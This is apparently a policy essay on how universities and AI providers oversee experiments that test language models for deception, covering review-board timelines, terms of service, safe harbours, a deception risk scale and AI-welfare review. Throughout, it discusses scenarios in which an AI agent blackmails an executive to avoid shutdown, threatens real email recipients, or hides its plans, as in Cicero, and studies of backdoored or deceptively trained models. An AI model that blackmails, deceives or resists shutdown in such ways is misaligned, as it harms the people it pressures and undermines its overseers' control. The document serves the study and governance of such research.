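| UT Southwestern, December 2023 to December 2024 | 9–25 | 24–51 | 38–85 |
| Boston University, third quarter of 2026 | 7 | 5 | 22 |

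AAHRPP's 2021 figures measure review time from when an application is complete, so they leave out the time a researcher spends supplying missing documents. The University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* explains that AAHRPP has counted from the day of submission since its 2024 metrics. AAHRPP's older medians therefore probably understate how long researchers waited, and they are not directly comparable with the newer ones.

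Some reviews also take much longer than the median. At Boston University, a quarter of exempt studies took 17 days or longer, and the slowest took 50. At Virginia Commonwealth University, the combined median for exempt and expedited studies was 43 days in January 2026, 34.5 in February and 18 in March, according to the university's *HRPP Metrics for January*. Those months had only 26, 18 and 12 new studies, so a few difficult applications could have changed the medians a lot.

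None of these figures is specific to AI. A board might review Variant A faster than a typical exempt study, because Variant A has no participants. The board might take much longer over Variant D, in which the agent can email strangers, because it would first have to decide whether the agent's messages count as the researchers' own.

Variant B has paid participants, so the board clearly has authority over it. If a group waits 22 days for expedited approval, the delay comes from the review itself rather than from uncertainty about the board's authority.

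### The wait compared with the time between models

A two-week delay matters more in this field than in most because readers want results for current models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The releases were 97 and 29 days apart.

Suppose a group had decided to run Variant A on GPT-5 and applied for a determination on the day the model came out. At AAHRPP's median of 12 days, the wait would have taken up an eighth of the time before GPT-5.1 was released. If the group had applied on the day GPT-5.1 came out, the same wait would have taken up two-fifths of the time before GPT-5.2. At Virginia Commonwealth's January median of 43 days, the determination for GPT-5.1 would have arrived on December 25, two weeks after GPT-5.2 came out.

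The group could have avoided nearly all of this delay. Whether Variant A involves a human subject does not depend on the choice of model, so the group could have applied while still writing the scenario and described the systems being tested as commercially available language models. One determination should then cover GPT-5 and its successors. If the board wanted to be told about each new model, the group could file an amendment, which need not take long. Utah State University says it usually reviews amendments on the day they arrive, though it asks researchers to allow ten business days.

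An early application is less useful if the design keeps changing, which was one of the worries at Oxford's workshop on AI research. A group that starts with an invented mailbox and later wants to use a donated one must ask for a new determination, because the first was based on the invented mailbox. That delay has a purpose, since the new design involves real people's private messages.

Most researchers who go through ethics review do not seem to find it unreasonably slow. In the first half of 2026, Boston University asked lead researchers whether the review time for their study was acceptable, and 91% said it was. The survey covered 92 studies that had reached a decision, so it left out researchers who had given up or never applied.

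### Applications that needed no review

Some researchers ask a board about projects that turn out to be outside its remit. In the nine months to March 2025, Indiana University received 201 requests to determine that a project was not human-subjects research and 1,687 applications for exemption. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 2% of reviews ended with a finding that the project was not human-subjects research and 67% were exemptions, according to the university's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

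These numbers suggest that unnecessary applications are a small part of a board's work, but they are weak evidence about AI research, because they cover every discipline and neither university reports how many of the projects tested a language model. They also leave out researchers who filled in a full application for an exemption when a shorter form would have done. A request that ends in "no human subjects" may still have been useful, since the letter may later satisfy a journal or conference.

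The burden falls partly on the IRB office. In AAHRPP's 2021 figures, the median academic office had one staff member for every 181 active studies. If a university's computer scientists submitted every chatbot test for review, its IRB office would have less time for studies involving patients. Marymount University has deliberately accepted this burden by requiring IRB review of all research that uses AI.

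Some guidance should help researchers avoid delays. Emory University (2026) says that a model's errors are mainly a scientific issue if the study only analyzes existing data and the output does not affect participants. By that reasoning, the group running Variant A could treat a wrongly scored transcript as a statistical problem and not involve the board.

Outside the US, universities sometimes review work that seems even less likely to harm anybody. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of service of five AI companies. Although these documents are public, the paper reports ethical approval from the University of Bath. It does not say whether the university required approval or how long it took. A researcher at a British university that reviews such studies would be wise to assume that a blackmail experiment also needs ethics review.

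### Fear of later blame

There appears to be no public account of a university group dropping an elicitation experiment because it could not tell who was responsible for reviewing it. Such a case is still plausible, because a doctoral student might reasonably worry that a headline about blackmail would lead the university to ask who approved the work, and that "nobody had to" would sound evasive.

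A determination would only partly protect that student. The University of Minnesota's board found no human subjects in the Linux study, but the university was still banned. Such a finding concerns only the board's jurisdiction, so it does little to placate people who are angry about the experiment itself.

But those people were angry because the researchers had deceived them. Variant A gives strangers no reason to complain, so the group should worry much less about the Minnesota case than anybody planning Variant D should. If a group disconnects the agent's email tool because it fears blame, the fear has probably done some good. An estimate of the research lost to deterrence should count only the experiments that were worth doing, and a list of abandoned projects would not separate those from the reckless ones.

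### Biosafety professionals and an ambiguous policy

The most detailed evidence on how universities respond to unclear review rules comes from biology. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, studied reactions to the US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research. In October 2024, seven months before the policy was due to take effect, they held a two-day workshop for 45 people in Reno, Nevada. Most worked in biosafety or research compliance, and some were scientists. The organisers invited them through professional networks and tried to include a range of jobs and types of institution.

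The participants, who were promised anonymity, held 16 small-group discussions and two larger ones. The researchers sorted the transcripts, more than 200,000 words in total, into themes. They did not start with a hypothesis or count how many participants held each view.

Most participants supported the policy's aims but could not tell what it covered. They objected to undefined words such as "directly", "reasonably" and "highly". One said that researchers at their university changed the range of hosts that common laboratory bacteria can infect "all the time", and that the policy, read literally, might require a review of each project. Another said that colleagues were "almost catatonic" because they did not know what to do or how to train anybody. Several expected universities with the same rules to reach different answers.

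One participant in the study was "stalled out" because the university's research integrity office saw no point in acting until the funding agencies issued guidance. Another university went ahead with plans but kept them flexible. A third participant wondered whether staff would have to go back through 200 existing projects. The guidance never became important because the government withdrew the policy before universities had to follow most of it.

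Some participants expected researchers to respond by choosing their words carefully. One predicted that lead scientists would become "wordsmiths" who could describe a project so that the policy did not apply. US researchers planning a live-agent experiment can do something similar by describing the study as being about the model.

The study has serious limits as evidence about AI deception. It covers only the life sciences, and most participants were overseers, so it reveals little about how working scientists decide whether to start a project. Participants feared that risky research would move to places with weaker rules, but the study documents no case of this and does not count delayed or abandoned experiments. Laboratories at the university that stopped preparing its procedures may have carried on as before.

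The biosafety staff also had a policy that certainly applied to some of their university's work and could cost it federal money, so it made sense to wait until they understood it. No policy requires anything of a US group that wants to run Variant A, and the group can start without seeking review. People tend to be cautious when a rule is ambiguous but may go ahead when there is none, so the workshop probably overstates how much unclear authority would slow elicitation experiments.

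The analogy is closer for a university such as Marymount, which has announced a rule on AI research without making clear what it covers. A researcher there is in much the same position as the participants who asked for worked examples and a phone number.

### Demands for an approval that nobody can give

A co-author's university or a grant officer may ask for proof of ethics approval before work begins. For Variant A, a US board cannot approve the study under the Common Rule because there is nothing for it to review, but it can usually document that the study is not human-subjects research. Utah State University, for example, gives researchers documents to support such a decision, and a sensible partner will accept those.

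A less flexible partner might have a form that accepts only an approval number. A funder worried about misuse might ask for clearance from a dual-use committee, though in the US such committees have federal authority only over biology. Either demand could hold up a project, and a university could resolve it quickly with a letter from a senior official. No public example of such a dispute over an AI deception study is known, so for now these delays are a reasonable guess.

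The closest documented case in AI research involves a company's permission. Davidson and colleagues found that OpenAI's terms prohibited use for national security or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval", but they found no link for requesting it. They warned that research funded by the military or security services might therefore be unable to use OpenAI's models. An academic in that position knows who has authority but has no obvious way to reach them. A defence agency that funds work on deceptive AI could face this problem before any ethics committee became involved.

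### Studies that went ahead

Published studies such as Rivasseau's and *AM-Bench* show that unclear authority does not stop every researcher. But Canadian universities led both, so these studies are weak evidence about the effect of US rules.

It is also hard to tell from a paper what review took place. Rivasseau doesn't mention review, and may never have considered asking an ethics committee, may have asked and learned that no review was necessary, or may have seen no reason to report an approval. Even one sentence saying which of these happened would make a paper more informative.

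Published studies cannot show that nobody was deterred, because abandoned projects leave no papers. If every published elicitation study had gone ahead without review, we could conclude that researchers who want to do this work can do it, and that conference reviewers do not routinely reject it for lack of approval. But if ten groups had run their experiments and another ten had given up, the published record would look the same as if only ten had ever been interested.

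Better evidence would have to come from the researchers. Someone could survey a broad sample of people who work on language models, asking whether they had dropped or weakened a project in the past two years, and why. The question should not mention ethics review, since people readily blame a committee if prompted. One could also compare how many AI deception studies a department produces before and after its university publishes a clear rule, but most departments produce so few that the comparison would take years.

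### Model access and cost

If universities do run fewer of these experiments than they could, the reason may be limited access to models rather than unclear authority. Academics usually cannot test a model before its release, whereas a lab's own staff and a few invited assessors can. Academics also have less access to the models they do test. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that rigorous testing often requires a model's internal probability scores, the version from before safety training, and a copy that the company will not alter or retire during the study. Companies rarely provide these for their commercial models.

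Lack of access matters most for experiments on why a model deceives. It does not explain why someone would not run Variant A, which needs only the ordinary paid service.

Cost is also a poor explanation for the smallest studies, since Rivasseau needed only 160 responses. *AM-Bench* used 8,750, which a well-funded group can pay for but a student probably cannot. Costs rise again when researchers train models themselves, as in Variant E, the release of a model trained to blackmail.

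### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

A university group that tests a commercial model also depends on the company's permission. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors argued that AI companies' terms of service were discouraging the people who might find faults in their products. The terms banned many techniques that testers use, such as getting round a model's safeguards, and let the company close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. If a laboratory uses one account for all its work, a suspension could end several projects at once.

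They described some effects of this uncertainty on researchers:

- Many wait until somebody else has published a similar test and then copy its methods, so important work starts late or stays narrow.
- Some choose milder topics because they do not know how a company will react to alarming results.
- Some share findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to repeat and delays public warnings.

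This is the closest thing to direct evidence that unclear rules deter tests of AI models, but it is weak. Longpre and colleagues based these observations on informal talks among themselves and their colleagues, not a survey, and they were campaigning for a change in policy. They cited an article that one of them had co-written for the claim that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. They also covered more than AI deception, including models that reveal private data or produce illegal images.

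If researchers do wait for somebody else to go first, elicitation experiments now have an advantage, because a university group that copies Anthropic's blackmail test can cite the original as a precedent. Designs with no well-known precedent, such as Variant D, would not have this advantage.

The proposed legal safe harbour would commit companies not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting faults. A technical safe harbour would protect these testers' accounts from suspension. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or it could suspend accounts first and offer a transparent appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

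At the time, OpenAI had gone furthest by extending its protection beyond security research to academic work on model safety. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025), a policy brief by several of the same people, repeated that none of the seven companies assessed offered comprehensive protection. The brief summarises the earlier study, so it adds little independent evidence.

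### Provider terms in 2025 and 2026

More recent terms still leave researchers unsure what is allowed. Davidson and colleagues examined the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching a model's guardrails. Anthropic's terms were the most detailed. Google's were vague and spread over several documents, so it was hard to tell which applied. The researchers concluded that studies of how easily users can breach guardrails would be prohibited, whatever the purpose of the research.

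They did not discuss blackmail tests, but some of the terms they quote would matter to a group planning one. Variant A is arguably not a breach, because the group gives the model a mailbox and a motive and records what happens, without asking it to ignore its safeguards. Variant C, in which the agent reads real people's emails, is riskier, because OpenAI prohibited profiling people's private information without their authorisation and inferring sensitive facts about them. In Variant B, the group should not pretend to participants that the agent is human, since Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all restricted that. Variant D would be hard to defend under any provider's terms once the agent had threatened a real person. Variant E uses an open-weight model on the group's own computers, so the group has no account to lose, though the model's licence may contain restrictions.

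A group can also get into trouble without breaking a rule. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company uses automated systems to look for signs of harmful activity and can revoke access. The Variant A group would send the same scenario hundreds of times and get back threats. An automated monitor may not recognise that the victim is fictional, especially if the researchers have made the scenario realistic.

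Security researchers have somewhat clearer protection. In June 2026, the computer systems section of Anthropic's policy explicitly exempted security testing on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, subject to conditions. This exemption would help someone who uses Claude to look for flaws in their own network. It is much less clear whether it covers a study of whether Claude will blackmail a fictional executive, because that study tests the model's conduct rather than the security of a computer system.

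In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, offered a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith tests of its own AI systems, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. CyberScoop reported that the framework is also meant for people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour, which seems to include elicitation experiments. But adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but does not identify it or any other frontier lab as an adopter.

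Davidson and colleagues would prefer every provider to add a standard "Research Use" addendum to its terms, permitting genuine research on sensitive topics "with appropriate ethical oversight". This would be an improvement for most social scientists, but it could cause a problem for the group running Variant A. If a provider took ethical oversight to mean IRB approval, a US group whose experiment involved no human subjects would not qualify, because its IRB would have no jurisdiction to approve the work. A provider could avoid this by accepting a determination letter from the IRB instead.

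It is hard to say how often providers' terms deter anyone because, as with ethics review, the accounts we have come from people who finished their experiments. Davidson and colleagues did not interview researchers, which they named as a gap in their work. Providers evidently did not prevent Rivasseau's experiment or the LessWrong rerun of Anthropic's scenarios.

For a group deciding whether to run Variant A, though, an account suspension is probably the more serious worry. A letter usually settles the question of a board's authority after a couple of weeks, but a provider can change its terms at any time and close an account mid-study. The group could protect itself by testing only open-weight models, but it would then learn nothing about the commercial models most people use.

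## Proposals for closing the gap

In the US, Variant A, the blackmail test in an invented company, requires no outside review before it runs. Variant D, in which the agent can email strangers, may not require it either. The Deception Research Levels (DRL) would give reviewers a common scale for judging such experiments, but would not give anyone the power to stop one. Other proposals would give that power to funders, existing boards or a new committee.

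### How the Deception Research Levels work

Starace and colleagues modelled their scale on biosafety levels, which set laboratory precautions according to what a pathogen can do, regardless of the researcher's plans for it. They also leave the researcher's intentions out of their scores, because once a method is published, other people can use it for other purposes.

An evaluator first checks whether the system under study deceives. The scale uses a definition by Francis Ward and colleagues with three conditions:

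- The system intentionally causes a target's decision or action.
- The target accepts a claim that is false.
- The system does not itself operate as though the claim were true.

A system accepts a claim if it acts as though the claim is true and would act differently on learning that it is false. Researchers can test for this by changing the system's inputs and watching its behaviour, without deciding whether software has beliefs. Similarly, they can test whether a system intends an outcome by checking whether another course of action would have served it equally well if that outcome had been guaranteed. Under these definitions, a system can deceive by omission or with true statements, but bugs and honest errors don't count as deception.

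The evaluator then scores the research from 1 to 4 on five dimensions. One dimension is the number of ethical principles that misuse could compromise, out of five: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", which means people can understand a system and hold somebody responsible for it.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles compromised | None, or minimally | One or two, partially | Several | All five |
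| Severity | Inconvenience at most | Moderate, recoverable harm | Significant, possibly lasting harm | Critical, irreversible or cascading harm |
| Reversibility | Immediate correction | Reversible with effort | Difficult to reverse | Irreversible |
| Scale | An individual | Up to a small group | A community or platform | Society, or several platforms |
| Vulnerability | General population, no targeting | General population, bounded context | May affect vulnerable groups | Exploits vulnerable groups |

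The highest score on any dimension sets the level. Severity measures how bad the worst outcome would be, regardless of how likely it is.

Each level adds safeguards to those of the levels below:

- **Level 1:** approval from an institutional review board (IRB) or ethics committee, informed consent where it applies, a written account of how the deception works, and ethical disclosure in publications.
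- **Level 2:** an isolated code repository with access logs, published methods that leave out implementation details, and a discussion of dual use in every paper.
- **Level 3:** methods for detecting and countering the deception, which the researchers must develop alongside it. They must also register with an institutional review body, get external review before publication, and be able to shut the system down.
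- **Level 4:** access for vetted staff only, notice to a government body or regulator, an independent security audit before publication or deployment, redaction of critical details, and monitoring for misuse afterwards.

### A published score and two illustrations

Starace and colleagues scored eight published studies. In one of them, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in areas unrelated to code. Starace and colleagues gave the study a 3 for ethical principles because the trained behaviour had no benefit, did deliberate harm and hid it from users. The other scores were lower because programmers can usually patch insecure code and each user would have to deploy it. The scores average 2, but the highest one puts the study at level 3.

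Nobody appears to have published scores for a test like the blackmail experiment. The scores for Variants A and D below are my own, based on the published criteria.

| Study | Principles | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Vulnerability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley et al. (published score) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Variant A (author's own score) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variant D (author's own score) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

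Variant A gets the lowest score throughout because its threats go to a log file and a blackmailer would learn very little from its scenario. The description of level 1 also includes "laboratory demonstrations of deceptive behavior under fully controlled conditions", which fits the experiment well.

A threat in Variant D compromises three principles because it could harm the recipient, pressure their choices and leave them unable to tell who is responsible. If the recipient resigns or their marriage ends, the damage may last and would be hard to reverse. One agent with a mailbox will probably reach only a few people, but the researchers cannot rule out that one of them is already in crisis.

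Another scorer could reasonably give Variant D a 4 for reversibility, since nobody can make a spouse forget an affair. That change alone would move the project to level 4 and require the group to notify the government. However, in scoring an AI that plays the party game Werewolf, Starace and colleagues gave a 2 for possible disclosure of personal information because they judged its consequences to be limited, even though the disclosure could not be undone. The highest score sets the project's level so that an average can't hide a serious risk, but this also allows one disputed score to decide the result.

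### Problems with applying the scale

The definition fits deception better than blackmail. An agent that truthfully threatens to reveal a real secret does not make anyone accept a false claim. The recipient in Variant D may wrongly believe that the message comes from a real colleague, but the agent may also be operating as though that were true, because the researchers have misled it. A strict reading of the scale might therefore include a blackmailer that bluffs but exclude one that tells the truth. A university that adopted the scale would need to add coercion and sabotage to the definition.

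Variant A could also be classified as level 3 under a different passage. Starace and colleagues write that research crosses into that level when "deceptive behaviors may emerge unpredictably within the system", which fairly describes what an elicitation experiment looks for. At level 3, the group would have to develop a detector before it could publish a simple test of commercial models. Variant A could therefore be outside the scale, at level 1, or at level 3, depending on which passage the evaluator relies on.

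The scale is also hard to apply before anyone knows the result. For example, Meta's developers trained the dialogue of Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, on a truthful subset of game data and wanted it to be largely honest. But when Cicero planned to attack a partner, a filter removed messages that would have revealed the plan, so the partner saw only friendly ones. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, and nobody explicitly told them that they were playing an AI. Starace and colleagues rate Cicero at level 2, but concede that the scale would not have flagged the project at the outset, because its developers neither designed nor expected the deception.

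Most elicitation experiments resemble Cicero in this respect. The researchers do not build a deceptive system, and they run the test because they don't know what the model will do. In the LessWrong rerun of Anthropic's scenarios, some models blackmailed in nearly every run and others almost never did. If the classification depended on the outcome, only part of that study would have needed safeguards, and the researchers would not have known which part until they finished.

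Starace and colleagues warn that a framework limited to systems that researchers intentionally make deceptive would miss deception that emerges by itself. Yet when they apply the scale to their own planned work, they treat the deliberate creation of a deceptive system as a "critical filter" that a project must pass. The scale would work better for elicitation experiments if evaluators scored what the agent could do by taking the opportunity it is given. For Variant D, evaluators would then consider the working email tool, which the group knows about from the start.

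So far only the scale's designers have published scores with it, and they acknowledge that other evaluators might disagree. Their score for their own project shows how much the scale depends on judgement. They built a game character that misleads players, almost always with true statements, and they describe the approach as a template with "no demonstrated defense", yet they gave it a 2 for reversibility. They gave Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive models a 3, partly because standard safety training could not remove the behaviour. The lower score has some basis, since the game character depends heavily on its game and game outcomes are recoverable, but an outsider might well have scored the project higher.

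The Level 1 safeguards require approval from an ethics body, but a US board has no authority to approve Variant A. The group would therefore not meet the requirements for the least risky category unless its university accepted a determination letter instead.

At level 3, researchers may be unable to meet the duty to develop countermeasures. Starace and colleagues admit that, given Hubinger and colleagues' results, they are asking for something the field does not know how to do, but they see this as a sign of where research is most needed. The duty seems too strict for Variant E, the release of a model trained to blackmail, because the group wants to release the model so that other laboratories can develop the countermeasures. Controlled access would serve the same purpose.

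Starace and colleagues want review boards to flag AI deception research for classification, conferences to ask authors for a score, and funders to give extra scrutiny to projects at level 3 and above, but adoption is voluntary. A board cannot flag a project that nobody submits to it, and conferences see experiments only after they have been run. Funders could require a score before the work begins, and Stanford University has tried a similar kind of review.

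### Review as a condition of funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020. Applicants to a participating grant programme describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. After the programme decides on scientific grounds which proposals it wants to fund, at least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal's statement. The panel can ask for changes, and the programme does not release the money until the process is complete. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the process takes one to two weeks.

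Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) reported in *ESR* on the first 41 proposals. The panel asked for a further response on 16 of them (39%), made up of all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported every project. Among the researchers who answered a survey about the small grants, 58% said the process had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again.

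The survey is encouraging but does not show that the projects became safer. Researchers from 23 of the 35 projects answered, and the uncertainty range for the 58% figure is 37% to 77%. In follow-up interviews with 16 grant holders, only four could name a specific change they had made, although six others were at an early stage and expected some effect. The people who designed the ESR also wrote the study, which did not measure researchers' views beforehand. Some participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.

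The ESR has lasted longer than many similar schemes. By November 2024 it had reviewed over 160 proposals, involving more than 250 researchers and $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute. Reviewers or researchers raised deliberate misuse as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due in August 2026, still required a one-page ESR statement and listed the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria.

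In one case resembling Variant E, a team realised that its software for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic could also be used to develop poisons. The team promised to publicise the appropriate uses and monitor users, but the panel pressed for more. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR for help. A group planning to release a blackmail model could have the same conversation while it can still choose a safer form of release.

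For Variant D, the panel could ask about the email tool before the experiment, whether or not the recipients count as human subjects. But the research group might add the tool after receiving the grant. An IRB requires researchers to amend their protocol when the design changes, whereas Bernstein and colleagues planned to revisit projects only through annual grant reports. The European Research Council is firmer with ethically complex projects and makes researchers' promises to reduce risks part of the grant contract.

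The main weakness of this approach is that it reaches only researchers who need grants. A study as small as Rivasseau's doesn't need one. A funder's review would probably catch projects that train models, which cost more, but miss a student who connects a commercial model to an email account.

It is also labour-intensive. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), several of whom help to run the ESR, concede in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals would take a lot of academics' time and could turn into a perfunctory checklist. Stanford HAI suggested that the National Science Foundation, a major US funder, could reduce the burden by adding one or two suitable reviewers to its existing grant panels instead of setting up a separate process.

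### A wider remit for review boards

Universities could instead use the boards they already have. Lifting the restriction on considering long-range effects would not be enough, because universities would also have to change which projects the boards receive. Microsoft's internal ethics programme offers a model because, according to Stanford University, it includes risks to society in its definition of human subjects.

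*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes the narrower proposal that review boards and remotely operated laboratories require "explicit, logged human authorization" for any physical experiment that an AI initiates, any irreversible intervention and any release of a self-modifying agent. The proposal concerns AI systems that do scientific work and does not discuss tests of deception. It would still suit Variant D, because sending a threat is irreversible and a person who had to authorise each email would probably stop it. Variant A would need no authorisation, which seems right.

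Waeiss and colleagues oppose giving IRBs more to do, in response to a proposal by Chapman and colleagues that IRBs address harms to groups, such as communities that a study might stigmatise. They argue that boards are already overburdened and that members often lack training, sometimes even in the regulations they apply. They add that there is still no good evidence that compliance with IRBs protects participants, and they worry that a larger role would encourage researchers to treat ethics as somebody else's job.

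These are good reasons not to send every chatbot test to an IRB. They are weaker objections to a rule that covers only live-agent experiments. Those are presumably much rarer, and a board reviewing them would mostly do its usual job of protecting people from a study while it runs. Variant E is less suited to IRB review, because a board would have to predict what strangers will do with a model.

### A separate committee for hazardous AI research

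A university could keep its IRB as it is and create a committee with enough technical knowledge to judge Variant E. No one appears to have published a detailed proposal for such a committee at a university. Germany's committees for security-relevant research are similar, but they can only advise.

The closest proposal for a body with binding powers comes from *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), which suggests an international oversight organisation of AI researchers, policymakers, ethicists and security experts. It could require prior approval for high-risk AI research, much as IRBs do in medicine. One advantage is that the same rules would apply to companies and universities. But governments would have to agree to create it, and the paper's only example of high-risk research is work aimed at artificial general intelligence. An organisation focused on such work would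 be unlikely to review a student's deception experiment that uses a fictional mailbox.

A university committee would do better to choose projects for review based on what they can do rather than their subject. It could review projects whose agents can reach outsiders or whose researchers plan to release a model trained to cause harm, even if those projects don't involve deception.

Such a committee might see too few cases to build expertise. German committees have reported very few computer science cases. Several universities could share one committee, which would also make it easier to find reviewers who are not close colleagues of the applicants. Waeiss and colleagues warn, however, that new oversight bodies tend to communicate poorly with existing ones and apply rules inconsistently. Both the IRB and the new committee could review Variant D, or each could assume the other was reviewing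 it. A university would have to specify in writing which one handles the case.

### A written route for work that needs no review

For Variant A, the researcher may need nothing more than a document saying that no review is necessary. Boards already issue such letters about human subjects, but a letter of that kind takes time and covers only one question. A university could combine the relevant questions in a short form. The researcher would confirm that the study:

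- has no human participants and uses no real people's private data
- runs an agent that cannot send anything outside the test environment
- will not release a model trained to deceive or blackmail
- involves no biological work that falls under other rules

If all four statements were true, the university would issue a dated letter the same day, and the group could show it to a conference, funder or AI company. The letter should say that no review was required, so that nobody mistakes it for ethical approval. It would no longer be valid if any of the answers changed.

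The drawback of this route is that it relies on researchers to judge their own projects. In the ESR's first year, the panel passed 25 small grants without asking for a response, but in 18 of them its members had raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned. Most of those issues were presumably minor, since the projects passed, but a researcher who filled in a form without a panel review would not have heard about them.

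People can also be wrong about containment. Before Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, a member of its staff could have signed the second statement in good faith. The university could reduce this risk by asking for evidence, such as a record of the test environment blocking a message to an outside address. It could also check a few completed forms at random. These checks would take far less work than reviewing every project, and they would catch the mistake most likely to turn Variant A into Variant D.

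### Review for the sake of the AI

All of these proposals aim to protect people. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that experiments might also need review because they could harm the AI. This depends on whether an AI system has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. If it does, Variant A may no longer be the harmless version. The group tells a model that somebody is about to shut it down, puts it under pressure, and repeats this 100 times, and any harm to the model would not depend on whether the emails reach anybody.

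Basl and Schwitzgebel, in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, proposed overseeing AI research with committees similar to those for research on animals and stem cells. Members would include AI designers, scientists who study consciousness, ethicists and interested members of the public, and they would weigh the risks to an AI against the benefits of the research. Basl and Schwitzgebel expected such committees to permit all AI research then under way, because most mainstream theories of consciousness implied that existing systems had no experiences that mattered morally. They wanted the committees in place before researchers built systems that might have such experiences.

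*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) treats human-subjects boards as a useful guide to the extent that future AI systems resemble humans, and animal care committees to the extent that they resemble other animals. It recommends precautions in proportion to how likely and severe the harm is, and it notes that AI safety and AI welfare can conflict. Elicitation experiments are a plausible example, since they may put a model under pressure in order to protect people from it.

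Some researchers already take precautions on their own. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), the experimenters directed harsh criticism at a model to see what it would give up to avoid the criticism. They found no established standard for how unpleasant such a stimulus may be, so they ran pilot tests to choose a level. They went ahead because they thought the knowledge could protect many future systems.

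*The Pain Axis* (2026) describes more specific rules. Its researchers altered models' internal activity to study how the models represent pain. When possible, they used the weakest alteration that had a measurable effect. They also tracked runs to prevent needless repetition and avoided unnecessarily extreme scenarios. They decided against debriefing the models because it would have exposed new copies to the same possibly harmful conversation for an uncertain benefit. A human participant in Variant B can be told afterwards that the threat was not real, but there may be no useful equivalent for a model.

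A committee could adapt some of these rules to Variant A fairly easily. It might ask why the group needs 100 runs per model, or whether a milder scenario would answer the same question. A milder scenario could damage the research, though, because a study of how models behave when facing shutdown has to make shutdown seem likely.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows whether current models can be harmed, and a committee cannot weigh a harm it has no agreed way to detect. Behaviour, the usual evidence, is also unreliable here. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) proposes protections that depend on observable behaviour while a system's status remains uncertain. But language models learn from human writing, so a model that pleads not to be shut down may be reproducing what a frightened person would write. Elicitation experiments invite such responses, and a committee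 that relied on those responses might give the most protection to the models that write most dramatically.

Supporters can answer that uncertainty is a reason for precaution. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* points out that waiting for proof is a problem because the experiments needed to settle the question might harm a conscious system. *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that "conscious" has too many meanings to be useful here, and that it is better to ask whether a future model has the capacities needed for moral standing. This gives researchers a somewhat clearer target, though people also disagree about what those capacities are.

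The forum post *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like* gives a reason for such a policy that does not depend on AI systems having moral status. It suggests that how people treat AI systems in experiments could affect whether those systems are later willing to make deals with humans, because it publicly signals how humans treat AI in general. This is speculative, and the post accepts that the policy should receive fewer resources if it turns out to matter little.

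No committee discussed above has a clear duty to consider an AI's welfare, and the Common Rule protects only living individuals. A university could still ask researchers to avoid repeating experiments needlessly, since this takes little effort and saves computing time even if models feel nothing. It would need much better evidence of moral status to justify forbidding a shutdown scenario, because a ban could prevent researchers from finding out whether a model will blackmail the people who try to turn it off.
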